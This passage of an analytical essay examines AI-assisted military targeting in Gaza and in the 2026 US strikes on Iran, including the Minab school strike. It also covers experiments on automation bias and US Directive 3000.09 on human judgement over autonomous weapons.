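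Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used each tool. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families that lost several members. One would expect such losses from a campaign of strikes on men in their homes, but strikes on tunnels or high-rises can also kill families, and the figures don't show how the army chose the houses.

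In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented "NAZA", a documentary whose title is the Israeli military's shorthand for expected civilian deaths. It contains interviews with 24 soldiers and intelligence officers, recorded over three years. Some say the military used AI to identify suspected Hamas members and bombed their homes, often knowing that families were inside. AP's *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (2026) notes that the film builds on earlier reporting by +972, Local Call and The Guardian. The larger number of witnesses makes it harder to dismiss the first six as a few disgruntled people, but the same journalist found and interviewed both groups.

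The military says it could not verify who the film's witnesses were or what they had done, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*. Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reports that the military's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called the allegations false based on the promotional material and asked to see the whole film so that the army could answer each claim. The request was fair, but the military has also made it riskier for witnesses to identify themselves. The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel" and that the IDF was considering legal action over the film and its sources.

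The military's internal investigations have cleared up little in public. A newer +972 article says that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and had put no senior officer on trial. It also says that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. These claims come secondhand, through TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a strongly partisan report by Turkey's state broadcaster. If the claim about the records is right, the army could not have learned its real error rate from its strikes, because it would have counted every mistaken killing as a success.

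In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony that Yaniv Kubovich had gathered from former intelligence personnel, which Common Dreams summarises in *IDF Vets*. One veteran, A., described a strike on a Hamas commander under the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. The army had calculated that the strike would kill or wound about 100 people, and A. said they later realised that around 250 had died. Other counts of the dead are lower, but the case suggests that estimates of civilian harm could be badly wrong even when the chief of staff had to approve the strike.

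Kubovich's witnesses also give reason to doubt that the software was the main problem. A. said that the army brought reservists with no intelligence background into its targeting directorate to look for minor targets, and that they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Some of those people were fighters and others were not. A Facebook symbol is probably worse evidence than a score built from many records, and it was people who chose to rely on it. Removing Lavender would not have restored the careful process of earlier wars, because the army had also changed whom it was willing to kill and whom it trusted to draw up the lists.

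## The Maven Smart System and the strikes on Iran in 2026

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system like Lavender and the Gospel. It combines intelligence on one map, helps users pick targets and weapons, and sends strike requests to the people who approve them. US forces used it to help attack more than 1,000 targets in Iran, including a primary school, in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026.

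### From sensor feeds to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System platform grew out of the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users, though the estimate relies on Palantir's own claim about how fast the number is growing.

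The platform receives data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and written documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project is a source for CSIS. Image-recognition software searches the pictures and puts yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. The map also shows friendly forces and other intelligence about the area.

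Once a user selects an object, an algorithm can propose and rank units to attack it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the algorithm compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. As a hypothetical example, it could compare three weapons that can all reach the same rocket launcher.

| Option | Distance | Speed | Time to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone already in the air | 30 km | 300 km/h | 6 minutes |
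| Fighter jet | 120 km | 900 km/h | 8 minutes |
| Cruise missile from a ship | 400 km | 880 km/h | 27 minutes |

The drone ranks first unless it is too low on fuel to wait for a decision. A ranking like this helps a commander choose a weapon, but it does not confirm that the target is a launcher.

The user then picks an option and can order the strike from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an Army version in which the software passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do all this in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

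### Image recognition and the language model

Maven contains at least two very different kinds of AI, though public discussion often treats it as one. One kind, image-recognition models, takes in pictures and returns boxes and labels. Engineers train these models to recognise particular kinds of object, and they can fail when conditions change. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had performed worse as the weather shifted, and that developers then improved it.

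A large language model mostly works with text. It can answer a typed question, summarise documents, or look for patterns in thousands of detections that the image software has already made. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) explains that it can also produce a fluent summary that is wrong, because it works by predicting likely sequences of words. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but to check a summary of forty reports they have to read at least some of them.

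Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where no other leading AI company had put its models. It is less clear what officers used Claude for in Iran. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and draw up new lists after each round of strikes. CSIS describes a more modest role for Claude, mainly answering questions and finding patterns, and bases much of this on Palantir's documents and demonstrations. Chatham House wrote a month into the war that outsiders could not tell exactly how, or how much, US forces were using these tools.

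An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats both figures, which concern only speed, but gives no measurements to support them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Pigman asked how Maven had performed in the war.

By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over Claude's place in Maven. While renegotiating a contract from July 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. The Pentagon argued that commanders could not depend on software that might refuse a lawful task. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges military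 contractors to remove Claude from their defence work. Two courts have since ruled on parallel designations under different laws, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader law that does not require a bad motive (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

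### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with its suppliers. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20.

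CSIS quotes this passage as the most striking public measure of what Maven can do, so its publication does not add an independent assessment. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, officials from the Pentagon office that ran the project and contractors who built the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the interviewees had a stake in Maven's success. Her paper was meant to explain how the Army developed the software, not to evaluate it, and it does not define "performance" or give data for the comparison. Performance could mean the number of targets per day, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which suggests that speed mattered a lot.

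Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell and software now did all the gathering, the analysis would need roughly 3 per cent of 2,000 people, or 60. The corps used a third of that number. The software may also have taken over some of the analysis, some of the 2,000 may have had other jobs, or the exercise may have been easier than a war. A large saving in labour is still believable. It is harder to infer anything about mistakes from an exercise, because a practice range is unlikely to contain a former barracks that is now a school.

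Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. If a cell of 20 people made all of these decisions, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### A thousand targets in a day

The War on the Rocks essay's figure of 86 seconds per decision on the first day is the average interval between targets struck. Teams can work in parallel and review targets days or months before a strike, so the time spent reviewing each target depends heavily on how many teams there were and when they did the work.

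| Invented assumption | Total review time | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| One team reviews every target on the day of the strikes | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams work around the clock on that day | 480 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 teams work eight hours a day for the ten days before | 1,600 hours | 96 minutes |

Some of the first day's targets were old. US intelligence had identified the site in Minab as a military compound years earlier, and air bases and headquarters seldom move. However, targets identified years earlier may not have been checked recently. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. Unnamed officials directly involved in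 the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

Those minutes are the closest thing to a published timing of the process, but they cover drawing up a list of targets, including checking how well the targets fit the operation's aims. They do not show how long an analyst looked at each building on the list.

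Reviews may have been shorter in the slower weeks that followed than on the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In those weeks US forces were presumably attacking more targets they had only just found, such as launchers that had moved, which couldn't have been carefully reviewed long in advance.

To measure review time, analysts would need to know when each target entered the list and when somebody last examined the evidence for it. They would also need to know how many reviewers there were, how long each spent on a file, how many proposals the reviewers rejected, and whether commanders approved targets one at a time or in batches. Much of this work now happens on a single platform, so its records could probably provide some of this information. The Pentagon has not published such figures, and the degree of human oversight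 in the campaign remains unclear, as RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also notes.

### Human approval and analytical rigour

According to Chatham House, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision on which targets to attack and when. He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In the formal procedure, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all work on a target before a crew launches a weapon. This procedure would keep people in the loop, consistent with the US directive on autonomous weapons.

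Cooper's statement may well be true, and nothing published about Minab contradicts it. But it covers only who makes the decision, and leaves open what those people examined. A commander can approve a target in good faith based on a record that nobody has checked for years.

CSIS makes the stronger claim that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the interface lets people give the system tasks and validate the labels it produces. But CSIS offers no evidence of how carefully people validate those labels.

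Still, analysts can work faster without being less careful. Suppose an analyst once spent an hour on each target. By Cukor's estimate, less than two minutes of that hour went on analysis. If software now gathers all the information, the analyst could handle ten times as many targets and still have six minutes to analyze each one, more than three times as long as before. Having all the sources on one map should also make it easier to spot contradictions between them.

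This benefit depends on analysts spending the time they save on analysis, but a commander may prefer that they spend it on more targets. Gathering data by hand can also serve as a check, because someone who fetches an old record from one system and a new photograph from another looks at both and may notice that they disagree. Testing the claim would require comparing error rates with and without Maven on similar targets, and CSIS cites no such comparison.

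Even if analysts are just as careful with each target, a longer list will contain more mistakes. If *N* is the number of proposed targets, *s* the share that are really civilian sites, and *r* the share of those that reviewers catch, the expected number of mistaken attacks is *N* × *s* × (1 − *r*). For example, if one entry in 500 is a civilian site and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these, a list of 1,000 targets leads to 0.2 mistaken attacks on average, and a list of 13,000 to 2.6. Hitting the same 13,000 targets faster may not cause more errors overall, but it leaves less time to learn from the first error before the next strikes. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, on a day when its forces were striking about 40 targets an hour.

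### The school in Minab

The grounds of the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, were part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite pictures show that the school had walls and separate entrances by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website with information about its pupils and teachers, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

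At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Before the war, the main database's record went into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

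On the morning of Saturday 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds while classes were in session. Reporters from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, later interviewed teachers, parents and the first firefighters to arrive. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters, described their findings to NPR in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A preschool teacher told her pupils to get under their desks after the first explosion shattered the windows. When a second explosion followed soon after, she led the five- and six-year-olds into the street and told them not to look back at the burning school.

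Sources disagree about the interval between the strikes. A photo caption that both The Week and Fox News carried in March puts it at about 40 minutes. But N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions specialist, thought the pictures suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous hits on the school and the base, which fits the teacher's account better. The interval matters for human control because somebody might have been able to see the result of the first strike and stop a second one 40 minutes later, but not one that came within seconds.

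The number of deaths is also uncertain, but the counts are similar. Drop Site counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iran's figure is 168, which Chatham House reports as total deaths and Pigman as deaths of children. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, objected in March that all the figures came from the regime, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Drop Site's interviews have since weakened that objection. Zand also said that the pupils were children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that the regime used them as shields, but the children were civilians regardless of what their parents did.

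### The investigation

President Trump at first blamed Iran, without offering evidence. Within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. On 11 March several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake because it used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it".

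Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. In May, Cooper told Congress he was committed to transparency. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school and another American attack the same day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding, but courts might one day use it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

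As of mid-October 2026, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold back the Pentagon's own report on the school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. The difference could matter because a House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to hand the report to the armed services committee, a deadline that would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release.

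### Whether the software was at fault

There is no public evidence that Maven's image recognition mistook the school for a military building, or that Claude proposed the site. Everyone agrees that people had failed to update an old record, which contained an error. Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". RUSI agrees that old data would make this a human error, but thinks AI tools almost certainly played some part in handling the target.

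Klare writes in one passage that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate supervision. But he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and the other accounts of that assessment mention only outdated data.

Outdated records led to such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed a faulty method of locating the intended target, as well as old maps and databases. The record in Minab had been wrong for years before anyone put it into Maven, and nobody had corrected it under the slower procedures used in those years.

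Bloomberg's sources nevertheless said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both may be right, since the software may have worked as designed while its users thought it was doing a check that nobody was doing. That would be a form of automation bias. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted what their screens showed, whereas these officers seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

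This account comes from anonymous sources describing a report that nobody outside the government has seen. The sources were directly involved in the investigation, which makes them more credible. But officials whose own organisation failed to update a database have some reason to put some of the blame on a contractor. Hindustan Times and The Straits Times also report the reliance on AI, but both take it from Bloomberg, so they add no independent support.

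The officials also blamed understaffing. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of these units reviewed the site in Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Reviewers map the civilian surroundings of a target, among other things, so they might have found the school's website or its label on an online map, but the officials could not say whether that would have been enough.

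The War on the Rocks essay suggests using AI to challenge proposed targets as well as to find them. Palantir has since built something similar. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. The same person said it has already caught some anomalies. If so, the record for the school in Minab was probably not the only faulty one in the system.

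## Experiments on how people check machine recommendations

Governments present human approval as the safeguard against a bad recommendation, such as the outdated record that listed the school in Minab as a military site. It is hard to measure how often approval catches mistakes in war, because armies rarely publish what their reviewers rejected and don't always learn whom they hit. Experiments can answer part of the question, because researchers plant the wrong recommendations themselves and can count how many people notice.

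### Two ways to review a thousand targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything approves all 100 wrong targets. A more careful reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong targets, but also rejects 90 (10 per cent) of the 900 valid ones. This reviewer approves 850 targets, of which 40, or about 4.7 per cent, are wrong.

The careful reviewer looks worse on the measures a headquarters can easily see, even though most armies would say they want her. She needs 250 hours to review 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each, while a colleague who spends 20 seconds on each, as one Israeli officer said he did, finishes in less than six. If the headquarters wants 900 approved targets, she has to review about 1,060 proposals. Of her 150 refusals, 90 are mistaken, so a commander who follows them up will find that she is wrong more often than right. Her correct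 refusals are harder to notice because they prevent a strike and leave no damage to see.

If she still catches 60 per cent of the wrong targets and refuses 10 per cent of the right ones, more accurate software makes her refusals look even worse, because a larger share of them are mistaken. The results per 1,000 proposals are as follows.

| Wrong targets proposed | Errors she catches | Errors she misses | Valid targets she refuses | Share of her refusals that are mistaken |
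|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 70 | 28% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 99 | 94% |

A reviewer who learns that 94 per cent of her refusals are mistakes may well stop refusing. There is some evidence that people react this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

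Whether avoiding 60 errors is worth losing 90 targets depends on the targets. If a reviewer rejects a strike on a warehouse, analysts can look for more evidence and propose it again, but nobody can undo a strike on a clinic. People may also die if a reviewer rejects a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at a city.

### Redirecting a Tomahawk

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 in a single strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, a controller would have to decide quickly which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

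No trained operators existed yet, so the participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz. Each student solved two problems on paper, one with the computer's advice and one without. A grid showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long the student had to decide. In the version with advice, circles beside three of the missiles showed how well each one suited the target. For half of the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because of an intelligence report that it could not take into account.

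The students decided significantly faster with advice, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They gave more wrong answers when the advice was wrong than when it was right. A gap that large would appear by chance in only about one in 40 experiments if the quality of the advice made no difference.

Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that this does not establish cause and effect. The students with wrong advice also had an extra fact to consider, so their problem may have been harder. Each student saw advice only once, so the experiment could not show whether they would have become warier after a few mistakes.

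The result nevertheless influenced the next prototype, in which the computer would work out which missiles could reach the target and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. This division of work is sensible because software is good at checking the fuel and warheads of 128 missiles, but the final choice may depend on something that only the controller has heard.

### A robot that guessed

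In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes feel higher. Before a simulated drone mission, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

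A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answers before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
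| Decisions on killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen. Even when a plain machine gave its answers in a text box online, people changed 65 per cent of their own answers that differed from the machine's. So the effect depended only slightly on how human the robot seemed.

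Changing an answer is reasonable if the adviser is right more often than you are. The participants had little chance to discover that this one wasn't, because nobody told them the correct answers. A student who is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would agree in about eight rounds out of 12, while the random robot agreed in six, a difference few people would notice. The participants mistakenly assumed that a machine of unknown accuracy was good at the job. The online volunteers rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and those who rated it highest deferred to it most often.

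The marked photographs had also disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants who doubted it could not look at them again. They were in a position closer to that of the Patriot crews of 2003, who had a symbol on a screen and no way to see the aircraft. The experiment is a poor model of an analyst who can open a file and examine the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to resemble real military procedures.

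In one mildly reassuring result, participants were less willing to abandon an initial judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance on it

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

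In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they said the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the adviser's opinion was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored how much each person knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

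But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the adviser was often right. In practice, the average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin. It is sensible for someone that unsure to accept advice from a system that has had "extensive testing".

The researchers also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This does not show that a course in AI would have the same effect. The researchers measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, and people who know a lot about AI may also be more careful with this kind of puzzle.

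### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The most useful comparison between cadets and civilians covers easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could have seen this from the picture. The researchers estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to civilians.

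It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and most people first used AI chatbots in between. The civilians also came from nine countries rather than one. The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and people who can identify an aircraft need advice less. The statistical adjustment should account for some of these differences, but not for any that nobody measured. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones.

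### Distrust of good advice

A reviewer can also reject a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report an algorithm aversion rate of about 45 per cent for both cadets and civilians. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

The true rate is probably much lower, because the 516 rounds behind the cadets' figure seem to include those in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Keeping a right answer in such a round would count as rejecting correct advice. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and the AI was the adviser in four of the nine versions of a round, so 236 cadets would have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with an AI adviser. That is close enough to 516 to suggest that none were left out. The researchers acknowledge that their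 measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

They also cite the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Aegis could not in fact identify types of aircraft, but the crew did overlook the correct altitude on their consoles, so the incident is still a case of people failing to use good information from a machine.

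The aircraft survey provides weaker but less ambiguous evidence of distrust. People with the least background in AI switched less often than people with a little more, although they were no better able to judge the aircraft. People with perfect practice scores had good reason to trust themselves, and they also switched less, about 18 per cent of the time compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got everything wrong.

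### Remedies

Training, the remedy that armies mention most, doesn't remove the problem, although the cadets' results are encouraging. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown centre where Probasco works, concludes that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. It recommends that organisations set qualification standards for how well users must understand a system. What the training teaches probably matters too. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic. The study found that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it, so a course that mostly promotes a new system could do harm.

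Experiments with professionals give some support to showing people the evidence before the recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers who ran the study recommended displays that present information and leave the choice to the pilot, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

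Another approach is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which steps that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest testing a compulsory pause before the advice, or giving advice only on request. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. An independent first answer may help little unless the reviewer can re-examine the evidence when the machine disagrees. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports this, reporting that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. The machine's explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

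The case for slowing the pace is plausible, but these experiments support it only indirectly. In the aircraft survey, people switched 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and were harder in other ways, so the difference does not isolate the effect of time. In the drone simulation, participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but this did not help them because, unlike a reviewer with a file to read, they had nothing left to check.

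None of these experiments tested what happens when an army records refusals. A record would show if a reviewer never refused anything, but 150 refusals could come from a careful reviewer or from one who refuses at random. A better test would be to add known wrong targets to the queue, with safeguards to keep anyone from striking them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by showing them images of bags with fictional weapons inside. The army's test would measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. It would also help a careful reviewer, because her commander could see how many errors she had caught as well as how many targets she had refused.

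Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem to. If someone as skilled as the first reviewer checked the 850 approved targets in the example, the errors would fall from 40 to 16, but 81 more valid targets would be rejected. These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, the second will miss much of what the first missed.

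### From volunteers to trained staff

Defenders of military systems can fairly object that results from students and online volunteers may not apply to targeting officers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this objection. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used people who did small paid tasks online, often as fast as possible, and who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did something close to their real work. Much of the bias in the literature may therefore come from people who had no reason to check the machine's recommendations.

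Other differences suggest that real reviewers could do worse than volunteers. The experiments lasted minutes, and about half the advice was wrong. A targeting analyst may see hundreds of good proposals before a bad one, at the end of a long shift, with a commander waiting for more. Evidence about consistently accurate software suggests that this analyst is more likely to miss the error than someone who has just watched the machine fail. But military staff also have colleagues, several sources of intelligence and the knowledge that a mistake may kill somebody, all of which should help.

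The percentages, including the 58 and 67 per cent from the drone simulation, are therefore not reliable estimates of how often officers defer to targeting software in war. It is safer to generalise the finding that wrong advice can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone, because it also appeared among pilots doing a task from their own profession.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from individual bias. Recruiting better participants would not solve this problem. They suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory. The volunteers in these experiments worked alone, without a superior who had already decided that the target needed no further checking, and could reject the machine's advice by choosing the other answer.

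## What official rules require of human operators

An army's rules determine whether anyone has to check a system's recommendations for mistakes. The best-known rule of this kind is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its main requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

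### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "appropriate levels". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. US diplomats have defended the phrase at the United Nations, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, since a sailor facing a missile and an officer choosing a building to bomb should not have to follow the same procedure. But it also means that nobody can use the phrase alone to show that a particular procedure falls short.

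The rest of the sentence is a weaker requirement than it seems because it covers only design. A weapon can meet it even if its crew exercises no judgement on a given day. "Commanders and operators" includes an officer who set the weapon's limits hours earlier. Other paragraphs cover use. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement.

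The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and the directive lets the armed forces develop and use such weapons, usually after a special review.

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons much as the chair of the UN group did, so an operator who specifies only a model of tank has not selected the targets. Some homing missiles are harder to classify because they find their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets when it switches on.

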